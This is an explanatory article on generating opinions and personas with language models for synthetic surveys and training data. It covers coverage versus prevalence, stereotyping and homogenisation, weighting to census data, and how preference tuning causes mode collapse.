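# Using language models to generate opinions on contested questions and profiles of the people who would hold them

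## What the method is and what it is meant to supply

A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce several opinions on a disputed question and describe, for each one, a person who might hold it. Researchers and companies use the results to build synthetic populations: sets of invented people who stand in for real ones. The method is meant for contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values, interests or experience differ. Whether a city should ban cars from its centre is one of these. A user who asks a model for a range of opinions on it might get something like this (the answer is invented, as an illustration):

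- Ban cars outright, because exhaust fumes and traffic harm everyone who lives there. *Maya, 27, a graphic designer who rents a flat in the centre and cycles to work.*
- Ban cars but exempt disabled drivers and deliveries, because some people have no other way in. *Arthur, 71, a retired bus driver whose wife uses a wheelchair.*
- Keep the centre open to cars, because the shops depend on customers who drive. *Frank, 58, who owns a hardware shop and lives in the suburbs.*

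Each line pairs a viewpoint with a persona. A viewpoint is a position and the main reason for it, so a resident who wants the ban for clean air and one who wants it for quiet hold different viewpoints. A persona is a short description of an invented person.

### Why anyone wants such a list

Collecting people's opinions is expensive. The University of Michigan's *AI Is Replacing Humans in Responding to Some Surveys* (2026) links the interest in synthetic respondents to falling response rates, which have made polling far more costly. When the Pew Research Center surveyed its standing panel of US adults in February 2026, 87% of the members it contacted answered, but the cumulative response rate was 3%, counting people who had refused to join the panel or later dropped out. Giving reasons for an opinion takes more effort than ticking a box, and *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from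 Large Language Models?* (Hayati, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the cost of collecting such reasoned opinions as a motive for trying models instead.

A chatbot's single answer to a contested question doesn't show how people disagree about it, and asking again may not help. In an experiment in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model had to pick one of two outcomes, and it picked the same one in all 200 calls. When the researchers asked it to describe the whole distribution in one call, it correctly gave a split of 70 to 30. Asking for a list of opinions is meant to draw out the range of views that a model can describe but doesn't show when it gives its own answer.

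Researchers call this concentration on the few most probable answers mode collapse. One leading suspected cause is preference tuning, a late stage in the training of most chatbots. Raters, human or AI, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. In the classic version, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers adjust the chatbot so that this model scores its answers highly, with a penalty that stops the chatbot from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose six raters in ten prefer a balanced answer on the car ban and four prefer a blunt one. The scoring pushes the chatbot towards giving the balanced answer every time, rather than six times in ten. Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) warn in *FSPO* that pooling everyone's preferences this way may neglect minority viewpoints.

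The best-known use of the generated people is the synthetic survey, in which a model answers a questionnaire once for each persona and a researcher tallies the answers as if people had given them. A second use is product testing, in which the personas react to a design or a message before anyone pays for a real trial. One firm, Synthetic Users, combines detailed participant profiles with interviews run by several AI agents, according to *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026). A third use is training personalised assistants, which requires examples of different people wanting different answers. Singh and colleagues generated more than a million synthetic preferences for this purpose and used them to train a small model to infer a user's tastes from a handful of choices.

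### Opinions first or people first

The car-ban answer is an example of opinion-first generation, in which the model lists viewpoints and then describes who would hold each. In persona-first generation, the model receives or creates a profile of a person and then generates that person's opinions.

The persona-first approach goes back to Argyle, Busby and colleagues, who coined the term "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many* (2022) for survey answers that a model produces while speaking as a set of personas. For each participant in the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, they wrote a short first-person backstory from that participant's answers about race, gender, age, ideology, party and so on. They measured how likely GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, was to complete a sentence about the person's vote with the Republican or the Democratic candidate. Averaged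 over the whole sample, GPT-3 put the chance of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 at 0.391, against 0.404 among the real respondents. For Donald Trump in 2020 the figures were 0.472 and 0.412. The match was very close for strong partisans but little better than chance for pure independents, which suggests that much of the accuracy came from the party label. A companion study, in which GPT-3 listed words describing each party's supporters, cost $29 in model fees.

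To estimate the share of people who hold a view, a silicon sample multiplies each group's share of the population by the probability that the model gives that view when speaking as a member of the group, then adds the results. Suppose 40% of a city's residents commute by car. If the model supports the ban 30% of the time when speaking as a car commuter and 70% of the time when speaking as anyone else, the estimate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7, or 54%. Argyle and colleagues took the population shares from the survey, so the model had to get only the conditional probabilities right.

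Opinion-first generation began with 2023 work by Hayati and colleagues. They gave GPT-4 and several other models a statement, such as "It's okay to have privacy", and asked for opinions on it, "as many as possible from different people". Each opinion came with a verdict (agree or disagree), a word or phrase naming the value behind it, and an explanation. The request did not ask for full personas, and the "different people" had no names, ages or jobs. Hayati and colleagues wanted to find how wide a range of opinions a model could produce before it began to repeat itself, and they say that they did not compare the mix of opinions with survey or poll data.

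The two approaches start from different evidence. A silicon sample built on real respondents reflects the make-up of a real population, whereas an opinion-first list has one person per viewpoint, as with Maya, Arthur and Frank, because the format requires it. Persona-first generation also loses its link to a real population when the model invents the people, which is now common. Many systems mix the two orders. Singh and colleagues started with 1,500 personas, built from age, location and gender, but found the descriptions often too thin to produce different answers. They therefore had the model list viewpoints on each question, write an answer from each, and then judge which answers each persona would prefer.

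### Coverage and prevalence

Coverage is how much of the range of real people's viewpoints appears at least once in the generated set. Prevalence is the share of a real population that holds a given viewpoint. Suppose 50% of a city's residents want a ban with exemptions, 30% want no ban and 20% want an outright ban. The three-line answer above then has perfect coverage, but treating its personas as a poll would give each position a third, which overstates support for the outright ban and understates support for the ban with exemptions.

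A longer list does not solve this problem. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, use almost the same question as an example and point out that generating many distinct personas does not estimate how common those personas are. They also show why counting each persona equally is unreliable. If the model splits support for the outright ban into a clean-air viewpoint and a quiet-streets viewpoint, the ban's supporters go from one persona in three to two in four without any resident changing their mind.

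The reverse error, leaving out a view that some people hold, is easier to miss. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a question on which people split 70, 20 and 10% among three answers, while a model predicts 70, 30 and 0%. Total variation distance, a standard measure of mismatch, is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of shares. In this case it is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which looks like a good fit even though the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten gives.

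Coverage can be written as a fraction:

coverage = (viewpoints that the model generated and people hold) ÷ (viewpoints that people hold)

Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage, the share of residents' viewpoints that the model lists, with validity, the share of the model's listed viewpoints that residents hold. If residents hold five viewpoints and the model lists four, of which three match, coverage is 3/5 and validity is 3/4. If only coverage were measured, a model could raise its score by listing every position it can construct, including positions nobody holds. Both measures are less exact than they look, because a person or another model has to decide when two differently worded opinions count as the same viewpoint.

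Research on making models reflect human disagreement calls showing every reasonable view "Overton pluralism" and matching the share of people who hold each view "distributional pluralism". *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) explains that under distributional pluralism, an opinion that 70% of a population holds should make up 70% of the model's output. Yao treats coverage as necessary but not sufficient for faithful simulation. That seems right, because a synthetic poll cannot give the correct share to a viewpoint it never generates.

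Some uses don't require knowing how many people hold each opinion. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a deliberation in which a model supplied personas for perspectives missing from the room. One participant valued hearing from a university facilities worker because such a person knows where waste occurs. The participants didn't need to know how many facilities workers agreed. They found other personas less helpful because their views were too close to ones already in the group, which is a failure of coverage. A pollster, however, would have little use for a list of opinions without the share of people who hold each one.

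### Stereotyping and homogenisation

Stereotyping means giving a person the traits or opinions thought typical of their group, beyond what data on the group support. Homogenisation means that the generated opinions or people resemble one another more than real ones do. Stereotyping and homogenisation can each occur without the other.

Suppose a model writes forty personas for the car-ban question, half of them cyclists and half car owners, no two with the same age, job or street. Every cyclist supports the ban and every car owner opposes it, so the personas are stereotypes despite their varied details. In the real city, perhaps 60% of cyclists and 45% of car owners support the ban. If the two groups are equal in size, real support is 52.5% and synthetic support is 50%, so comparing only total support would reveal almost nothing wrong.

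Suppose instead that all forty personas, cyclists and car owners alike, favour a ban with exemptions and give air quality as the reason. This is homogenisation rather than stereotyping, because no persona has been given the opinion thought typical of its group. The responses leave out most of what the residents actually argue about.

The cyclists who all agree are an example of flattening, which is homogenisation within one social group. A model that gives every member of a group the group's supposed opinion commits both faults at once, because it exaggerates the difference between groups and erases the disagreement within them. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, nonetheless tested models from 2023 separately for flattening and for misportrayal, in which a persona resembles what outsiders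 say about a group more than what its members say about themselves. For example, when GPT-4 spoke about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

Newer models show both faults. Smith (2026), in the Pew study *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between demographic subgroups and to portray some responses as nearly universal. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured the pattern by building a synthetic counterpart for each of 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, in 28 countries, and comparing their answers to 15 attitude questions. Among the real people, the attributes listed in the persona accounted for about 19% of the variation in answers. In the synthetic answers, the persona produced 2.4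 times as much variation with GPT-5-mini and 3.2 times as much with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The synthetic answers also varied along roughly five independent dimensions, compared with nearly ten for the human answers.

The wording of personas can make a model exaggerate the differences between countries or shrink them. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, compared the differences between countries in simulated surveys with those in human data. Personas that gave only a country produced differences that were 184 to 501% of the human ones. Detailed profiles, with traits drawn from a fixed list, produced differences that were only 14 to 59% of the human ones. Part of that shrinkage may have occurred because the researchers drew the traits without regard to country.

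Researchers mostly use embedding distance to measure how similar a set of opinions is. A separate model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers (1,536 of them in Yao's study), so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each vector is pictured as an arrow, the distance between two vectors is zero when their arrows point the same way, and it grows as the angle between them widens. "Exhaust fumes are reason enough to keep traffic out" and "ban cars, the air is filthy" should be close together, although they share almost no words. The set's score is the average distance across all pairs of opinions, and a low score is a sign of homogenisation.

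The score is crude. "Ban cars" and "do not ban cars" can count as similar because they concern the same subject. The score also doesn't measure how common a view is, or whether anyone holds it. A high score doesn't rule out stereotyping, since forty personas whose opinions are determined entirely by whether they own a car could score very well if the two groups gave sufficiently different reasons.

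## How a question is turned into opinions, profiles and a population

Turning the car-ban question into a synthetic population takes up to six steps. A model lists viewpoints and writes a persona for each. A filter removes near-copies, the model expands the remaining personas, a check catches those that don't express their viewpoint, and weights set how much each persona counts. Most published systems use only some of these steps, and most were built for purposes other than polling, such as generating varied training data or simulating a panel of readers. Design choices that suit those purposes can distort a synthetic population.

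### Listing the viewpoints

Hayati and colleagues prompt the model to give a stance, then the values behind the opinion, which they call criteria, and then the reason. For the statement "The city should ban cars from its centre", an invented entry might read: *agree; clean air, health; exhaust fumes harm everyone who lives in the centre*. They put the criteria before the reason because they expected a model to give more varied reasons if it had to name the values first. They took the idea from debating, where a speaker who frames an argument around creativity makes different points from one who frames it around power.

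The stance can only be agree or disagree. Arthur wants a ban with exemptions, so he has to be recorded as one or the other, and then only his reason distinguishes him from Maya or Frank. If half the city shares his position, a count of stances won't show that it is the most popular view.

Most runs also gave the model a worked example, a different statement with ten opinions, five for and five against. Hayati and colleagues argue that the example doesn't determine the output, since the model sometimes returned an uneven split or fewer than ten opinions. But GPT-4 averaged 9.9 opinions per statement with the example and 6.8 without it, which suggests that the example has some influence. If the list on the car ban has five opinions on each side, the model may have copied that split from the example, so it isn't evidence of how opinion in the city divides.

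A variant called step-by-step recall gives the model no worked example. The model writes one opinion, which serves as the pattern for the rest, and the researchers request more in steps of three, up to 20. At each length, they count the different criteria in the list. On the car ban, the first eleven opinions might cite clean air, quiet, road safety, trade, disabled access and the cost of buses, and the next nine might only repeat these criteria in other words. The model has then reached what Hayati and colleagues call its saturation point. This is a limit of the model, and residents may hold views that it never produced.

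### Attaching a persona to each viewpoint

The simplest way to get from a viewpoint to a person is to ask who would write it. In *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024) showed a model text from web pages and asked who was likely to read, write, like or dislike it, a step they call text-to-persona. The model produced a paediatric nurse from a clinical guideline on giving injections to children. The researchers had found that adding a persona to a request changes what the model writes, and they wanted to use this to generate varied training data, such as maths problems.

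The model can be given a viewpoint instead of the web page. If the viewpoint is "keep the centre open to cars, because the shops depend on customers who drive", the model will probably describe someone like Frank when asked who would write it, and may describe someone like Maya when asked who would dislike it. Details in the text also shape the persona. "Ban cars" alone might yield an environmentalist, whereas a paragraph about loading bays might yield the manager of a delivery firm. Asking for the "likely" author has a weakness, because it can lead the model to describe the typical holder of a view. Plenty of car owners may want the ban, but a model has little reason to name one as the likely author of a text supporting it.

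Ge and colleagues noticed that the step would miss people who leave few traces on the web, such as children, beggars and film crews. They added a persona-to-persona step, which asks who is in a close relationship with a given persona, and ran it for six rounds. The nurse leads to a chronically ill child, a colleague and a medical supplier. Frank might lead to a shop assistant who comes in by bus, and Arthur to his wife, who uses the wheelchair. This should help coverage, but the new personas have no opinions attached. Someone still has to ask the model what the shop assistant thinks of the ban, which makes the method persona-first generation.

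In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure how ambiguous a policy is by how much readers disagree about what it permits, so they need simulated readers with different outlooks. They give GPT-5 the policy topic and an example pair, and ask for ten stakeholders "in pairs who have opposing interests in some aspect". They make three calls, each for ten stakeholders, because a single long call tends to produce a more uniform list. For the car ban, the pairs might be a shopkeeper and a resident with asthma, or a taxi driver and a tram planner.

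Opposing pairs make it hard for the model to leave out one side entirely. They also tie each opinion to a job or an interest, which comes close to stereotyping when the tie is stronger than in real life. A real city may have a great many people with little at stake, such as a resident who visits the centre twice a month and would mildly prefer fewer cars, and a list of stakeholders has no obvious place for them.

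Sometimes the model merges viewpoint and persona without being asked. When Singh and colleagues had a model list viewpoints on how to handle workplace conflict, the sample they printed was a list of people: a manager who wants to protect morale, a human resources professional who wants compliance with policy, an employee, a mediator and a cultural consultant. Each role has one concern. A similar list about a car ban would include only one shopkeeper, who worries about trade, and would leave out shopkeepers who want the ban.

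### Removing duplicates

A model that writes forty entries on the car ban will repeat itself. Ge and colleagues used two filters to remove near-duplicates from billions of personas. One divides the number of distinct words that two descriptions share by the number that appear in either, and drops one of the pair if the ratio exceeds 0.9. They estimated this ratio with MinHash, which compares short numerical summaries of the texts and so makes the job feasible at that scale. For example, "a cyclist who rents a flat in the centre" and "a cyclist who owns a flat in the centre" share seven distinct words and contain nine between them, so the ratio is 7/9, or 0.78, and both stay.

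The second filter compares the personas' meanings using embedding vectors and drops one of any pair whose similarity is above 0.9 (the maximum is 1). After both filters and a quality check, 1,015,863,523 personas remained. Ge and colleagues suggest a stricter limit, such as 0.5, for anyone who needs fewer personas and more variety.

Both filters compare people rather than their opinions, so a graphic designer and a retired nurse who want the ban for the same reason count as different. Forty personas can therefore pass and still hold only four viewpoints. Hayati and colleagues sorted opinions by the criteria, or values, behind them. They had GPT-4 group criteria with similar meanings, so that "joy" and "happiness" count once. On the car ban, "clean air" and "less pollution" would be grouped together, and "quiet" would stay separate. Two people inspected 1,159 of GPT-4's groups and judged that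 about 81% contained words with similar meanings.

The remaining fifth matters because a wrong merge can delete a viewpoint. A parent might want the ban so that children can cross the road, and a paramedic might want it so that ambulances can get through. Both might list "safety", but their reasons would lead them to different views on, for example, whether taxis should be exempt.

### Expanding the personas

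In early tests, Dong and colleagues found that a model given only a bare identity produced a narrow range of yes-or-no judgments, so they lengthen each persona description before using it. The model receives the topic and the description so far, and adds one very short sentence. Repeating this step four times turns a one-sentence persona into a five-sentence one.

Their worked example uses a question from a British citizens' assembly about whether to reduce the number of people in prison. GPT-5 produced a 67-year-old homeowner in Oakland County, Michigan, who would support the idea only if the savings went to property tax relief and local services. The prompt did not mention Britain, and Dong and colleagues note that the model was free to place its stakeholders elsewhere. In the added sentences, someone stole her car from her driveway and she paid a $500 insurance deductible. She wants a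 county fund to repay such costs, and she wants any reform to pause if car thefts rise in her ZIP code.

She is more vivid by the end, but all four sentences develop one grievance. The prompt tells the model to stay consistent about the person's position, and each new sentence builds on the last, so she becomes more specific without gaining a second interest or a doubt. Frank's profile would probably develop the same way. It would add a bad December, then a loading bay that the council took away, but nothing that gave him a competing interest, such as a daughter with asthma.

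Other systems decide in advance which details a profile should cover. *DeepPersona* fills in personas from a taxonomy of hundreds of human attributes, which its designers extracted from thousands of real conversations with ChatGPT. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes a collection of 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every person alive, with 1,290 attributes in a shared format. A taxonomy should prevent the single-grievance problem, since it makes the model describe Frank's family and health as well as his shop, but the extra attributes may not affect his opinion of the ban.

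### Filling the gaps at random

Singh and colleagues built a pipeline for personalised assistants that combines listing, matching and expansion. GPT-4o wrote the questions. Some were ones anyone might ask, and others suited people with a particular trait, such as questions about retirement for older people. For "How can I learn to cook a delicious meal?" the listed viewpoints included watching a video, using a recipe book and taking a class. A model then wrote one response for each viewpoint, using a separate prompt each time.

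To see whether this widened the range, they generated ten responses to each of 100 questions and measured how similar the responses were in meaning. The temperature setting in the first two rows below controls how often a model picks less probable words.

| How the responses were produced | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| One small model, temperature 0.3 | 0.96 |
| The same model, temperature 1.0 | 0.94 |
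| The same model, a persona for each response | 0.81 |
| The same model, a viewpoint for each response | 0.78 |
| Several models, a viewpoint for each response | 0.71 |

More randomness in the choice of words made almost no difference, while giving the model something different to write from made a large one, although viewpoints beat personas by only 0.03. Part of the further drop to 0.71 may reflect differences in style between models rather than in opinion, since the measure compares whole responses. The questions were also easy for this purpose, because a model can list five ways to learn cooking without touching on anything its developers trained it to avoid. Singh and colleagues deliberately left out questions about values and kept to recommendations, such as films and travel, where amplifying a bias would do little harm.

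A model picks the response that each persona would prefer. It sees every pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers discard pairs where the order changes its choice. Many of the early personas were too vague to produce stable answers, so the same persona might prefer vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next.

The remedy is to add details to the persona as they are needed. Suppose the persona is only "a 58-year-old man in Europe", and the two responses argue for and against the car ban. If the description settles which response he would prefer, the model labels the pair accordingly. If it doesn't, the model picks a response at random and adds a sentence to the description that would lead a later reader to the same choice. It might add that he values clean air over convenience. After many pairs, the description includes a page of preferences, and the model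 uses it to label all his pairs again.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect with entropy, a number for how unpredictable a choice is. If the model picks one of two responses with probability *p*, the entropy is

H = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*)

in units called nats. A coin flip, with *p* = 0.5, gives 0.69, and complete certainty gives 0. Before refinement the average was 0.64, which is what a model produces if it picks the same response about two times in three. Afterwards it was 0.13, or about 97 times in 100. The early personas had therefore told the model almost nothing about what they would prefer. The fall shows that the new descriptions are consistent, which is what an assistant needs to learn from. It doesn't show that they resemble anyone, because the procedure works by writing the chosen answer into the description.

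### Do random choices prevent stereotypes?

Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices may reduce the risk that a model will invent stereotypical people. If a persona goes through *N* pairs and each choice is random, there are 2^*N* possible combinations of preferences. Ten pairs allow 1,024 different people and twenty allow more than a million, including combinations that the model would never have produced on its own. Singh and colleagues add that listing several viewpoints per question makes stereotypical personas less common.

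The argument has some force, since a fair coin ignores age, sex and region and so cannot give the 58-year-old the opinion thought typical of 58-year-olds. But 2^*N* is an upper limit, because chance decides only when the description is insufficient, and each added sentence leaves less to chance. Once the description includes that the man values clean air, the model will probably infer his views on bus lanes and parking from the opinions it associates with that one. According to the published account of the method, the model also makes the random choice itself. Models can be bad at this, as in the experiment where one picked the same outcome 200 times out of 200.

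The three personas that Singh and colleagues print to show variety support this doubt. The first is a 51-year-old Asian woman, an artist whose paintings reflect her cultural heritage and who is interested in traditional medicine. The second is a 56-year-old Swiss man, a meticulous financial analyst who enjoys the tranquil countryside. The third is a 23-year-old man "from Africa", an activist who campaigns on how climate change affects local communities. A 46-year-old Asian journalist elsewhere in the paper is interested in feng shui. The opening line of each description comes from the seed persona, which the model wrote from age, gender and region before any random choice was made.

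The later sentences are less predictable. The activist enjoys dark humour, and the analyst appreciates "character customization", presumably in video games. These details seem to come from chance, and they make the personas less typical. But the personas also share some tastes: the artist likes natural meals, the analyst sustainable practices and the activist plant-based food. The coin flip only chooses between two responses, and a model wrote both of them, as well as the sentence that records the result. Three personas are too few to prove much, but Singh and colleagues chose these three as evidence of diversity.

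Where chance decides a person's opinion, group membership no longer predicts it, which is a further problem for anyone who wants a population rather than training data. If 60% of cyclists and 45% of car owners support the ban, a fair coin gives 50% for both, which removes the real difference along with the stereotype. Singh and colleagues also regenerated data when their users disagreed too much with one another, because a model learns more easily from users who overlap, but a pollster would want to keep that disagreement.

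### Checking the personas

A persona can drift from the viewpoint it is supposed to express, especially after several rounds of expansion. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) describes a round-trip check in which one model turns a set of priorities into a profile, and a second model reads only the profile and tries to recover the priorities.

To test whether groups of AI agents deliberate as citizens' assemblies do, Flechtner built the profiles from real people's answers. Before each assembly, participants had rated a list of considerations about the topic. An algorithm grouped participants with similar ratings into five clusters, and for each cluster Flechtner took the five considerations whose ratings differed most from the average. In an assembly on the car ban, one cluster might stand out for rating "clean air matters more than convenience" high and "shops will lose customers"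 low, along with three other ratings. A model then wrote a profile of six to eight sentences for each cluster, with no name, age, job or other social detail.

The second model chooses five considerations from the topic's full list and marks each as high or low. A profile passes if at least three of the five match and are marked correctly. If it fails, the first model receives a diagnosis and rewrites the profile. All 15 profiles, from three topics, passed after about six attempts each.

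The rule is lenient, since a profile can pass with two of its five priorities missing. Still, if the list has 30 items, a reader who guessed everything at random would pass only about 0.3% of profiles. The more serious worry is that six attempts select for profiles another model can decode easily, which favours blunt, one-sided people over ambivalent ones.

The instructions also exaggerate differences. They describe a cluster's rating of an item to the first model only as "very high" or "very low", however small its difference from the average. In one Swiss cluster, an item that members had rated just 0.64 standard deviations above the average was entered as "very high". Flechtner then had the agents answer the assembly survey and measured the average distance between the answers of two group members. In real assemblies this distance was about 18.8. Agents without personas were too uniform,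 at about 7.5, and agents with personas were too divided, at 27.7.

A round trip tests whether the text matches its target, and Flechtner's targets came from real people. If a model had listed the viewpoints itself, a successful round trip would show only that two models interpret the same words in the same way. Tests of behaviour have the same limit. *MatrAIx* reports that, in a controlled study of 400 trials, agents correctly showed or suppressed their assigned behaviour 91.5% of the time. The agents followed their descriptions well, but those descriptions may still be wrong.

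### Weighting the population

None of the steps so far yields the share of people who hold each view. Several of the prompts even set the balance of opinions in advance. The worked example that Hayati and colleagues used has five opinions on each side, and Dong and colleagues ask for opposing pairs. Removing duplicates also leaves one copy of each viewpoint, however many times the model wrote it.

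Flechtner's data show how large the error can be. In an assembly on energy, the 29 participants fell into five clusters of 1, 2, 2, 10 and 14 people, and each cluster became one persona in a group of five. The one-person cluster went from 3% of the assembly to 20% of the group, while the largest fell from 48% to 20%. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 0.43. Giving each cluster one persona made sense because Flechtner wanted every perspective in the discussion, but a poll of the five personas would badly misstate how common each view was in the assembly.

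The obvious fix is to weight personas so that the group matches a census. *SemaPop* (2026) describes a version of this for generated populations that uses raking, which adjusts the weights to match the known totals for one attribute, then the next, and repeats the cycle because each adjustment disturbs the others. Raking doesn't change the model or its output.

Raking adjusts the mix of people in a sample but leaves their opinions unchanged. In the earlier example, all twenty cyclists support the ban and all twenty car owners oppose it, so unweighted support is 50%. If a census shows that the city is 70% cyclists and 30% car owners, each cyclist gets a weight of 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4 and each car owner 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6, and estimated support rises to 70%. But if 60% of real cyclists and 45% of real car owners support the ban, true support is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45, or 55.5%. Weighting has then turned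 an estimate that was 5.5 points too low into one that is 14.5 points too high, because it gave more influence to the cyclists, whose support was overstated.

Uneven weights also make a sample behave like a smaller one, so *SemaPop* tracks the effective sample size, which is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 40² ÷ 46.4, so the forty personas count as about 34. Even 34 is too high, because the formula treats the personas as independent people, and twenty cyclists who all repeat one opinion are hardly independent.

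Starting from census data has the same limit as correcting towards it. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) describes a system that draws age, gender, education, occupation, region and income from census data and has a language model write the rest. The paper presents the result as statistically representative, which can be true of the census attributes but not of what the model adds. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) uses personas from a collection based on US census statistics. It is more careful, stating that the personas' attributes are not ground truth about what a user prefers.

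Personas drawn from real people's words avoid some of this guesswork. *Synthia* (2025) describes personas that a model writes from users' posts on Bluesky, a social network. But people who post on Bluesky are not a cross-section of any city, so the weighting problem remains. Researchers also can't look up the right combination of traits and opinions, because, as *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) points out, large real-world datasets are fragmented. One source may record who owns a car and another what people think of the ban, with no way to match the two person by person.

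The shares for the car ban have to come from a survey that asked residents about it. If the survey found 20% for an outright ban, 50% for a ban with exemptions and 30% for no ban, Maya, Arthur and Frank get weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the synthetic population reproduces the survey's totals. It might add the reasons behind those opinions, but the totals don't show how common each reason is. If one persona wants an outright ban for clean air and another wants it for quiet, we would know only that their weights must sum to 0.2. Splitting that equally would be a guess, and only data on residents' own reasons could show the right split.

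## Theory: why the opinions narrow and the profiles become stereotypes

The mathematics of preference tuning helps explain why a model keeps generating the same few opinions, and economists' account of human stereotypes helps explain why the model assigns those opinions to such predictable people.

### How tuning turns a small preference into a large one

The reference model is the chatbot as it was before preference tuning. It produces each answer *y* to a question with probability π_ref(*y*), and the answer's predicted score from raters is its reward, *r*(*y*). Developers adjust the probabilities π(*y*) to make this quantity as large as possible:

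average reward − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) over the answers that the tuned model gives. It is zero when the tuned model matches the reference model and grows as the two become more different. A larger β means a larger penalty for the same divergence.

At the best solution, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot raise the total. That is true only when *r*(*y*) − β ln(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) has the same value for every answer, and rearranging this condition gives

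π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/β)

where ∝ means that the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the reference model gives four views on the car ban 40, 30, 20 and 10% of the time, and raters score the first view 0.1 higher than the other three, which are tied. With β = 0.1, the first view's weight is multiplied by exp(0.1/0.1), or 2.72, and rises from 40 to about 109. The other views' weights still add up to 60, so the first view's share becomes 109/169, or 64%. Halving β would square the multiplier and raise that share further.

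| View | Reference model | After tuning, β = 0.1 | After tuning, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 64% | 83% |
| Second | 30% | 18% | 8% |
| Third | 20% | 12% | 6% |
| Fourth | 10% | 6% | 3% |

Developers usually convert scores into choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), where *r*_A and *r*_B are the answers' scores. Under this formula, a gap of 0.1 means that raters choose the higher-scoring view only 52.5% of the time. A nearly even split among raters can therefore raise that view's share of answers from 40% to 83%.

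The earlier example, in which six raters in ten preferred a balanced answer to a blunt one, works the same way. If the reference model gives the two answers equally often, the odds of a balanced answer after tuning are 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1, the odds are 60 to 40, the same as the raters' split. With β = 0.1, they are about 58 to 1, so the tuned model rarely gives the blunt answer.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give 0.001 as a commonly used value of β. At that value, if two answers were equally common before tuning, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better-scored one more than 10^43 times as likely as the other. They conclude that losing variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, so better optimisation wouldn't prevent it.

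This conclusion assumes that training reaches the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. The value of β also means little without the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Developers of commercial chatbots rarely publish either number, so the formula gives the direction of the effect but not its size in any particular product.

The formula is consistent with two descriptions of the penalty's role that seem to conflict. Korbak (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, credited the penalty with avoiding collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure toward collapse to maximizing average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. Without a penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, and any positive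 β causes less collapse than that. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that the optimum gives some probability to every answer that had some under the reference model.

But someone collecting opinions can still miss a view that has a small probability. In the last column of the table, the fourth view has a 2.8% chance of appearing in each answer. Twenty separate requests would all miss it about 57% of the time, compared with 12% for the reference model. Training may also narrow the mix more than the formula predicts. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that if a model cannot represent the ideal mix, a small β drives it towards a narrower one.

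### Why raters might favour the common view

The formula does not in itself favour common views. If raters score all four views equally, the shares stay at 40, 30, 20 and 10% whatever the value of β, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out. Raters could even make a rare view more common. With β = 0.1, the fourth view would have the same share as the first if raters scored it higher by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14. So the formula explains a narrowing towards common views only if raters tend to score common views higher.

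Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. They start from findings in psychology that people like text that is familiar and easy to process, and they call the resulting tilt in the ratings typicality bias. They write the reward as

*r*(*y*) = *r*_true(*y*) + α ln π_ref(*y*)

plus a noise term that is the same for every answer to a question and so cancels out. Here *r*_true is the answer's real merit, and α measures how much raters favour text that the reference model finds probable. Putting this reward into the tuning formula gives

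π\*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*)^γ · exp(*r*_true(*y*)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If the four views have equal merit and α equals β, then γ is 2 and tuning squares the shares. The squares are in the ratio 16:9:4:1, so the views end up at 53, 30, 13 and 3%. As γ grows, the most common view's share approaches 100%. Equal merit is the natural assumption for a contested question, where no view is simply correct, and typicality then determines which views tuning favors.

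To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness scores from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. They measured each answer's probability with two base models (models without preference tuning) and checked whether raters found the more probable answer more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65. An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had 42 to 47% higher odds of being rated more helpful. In four other preference datasets, the more probable answer was favoured 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance.

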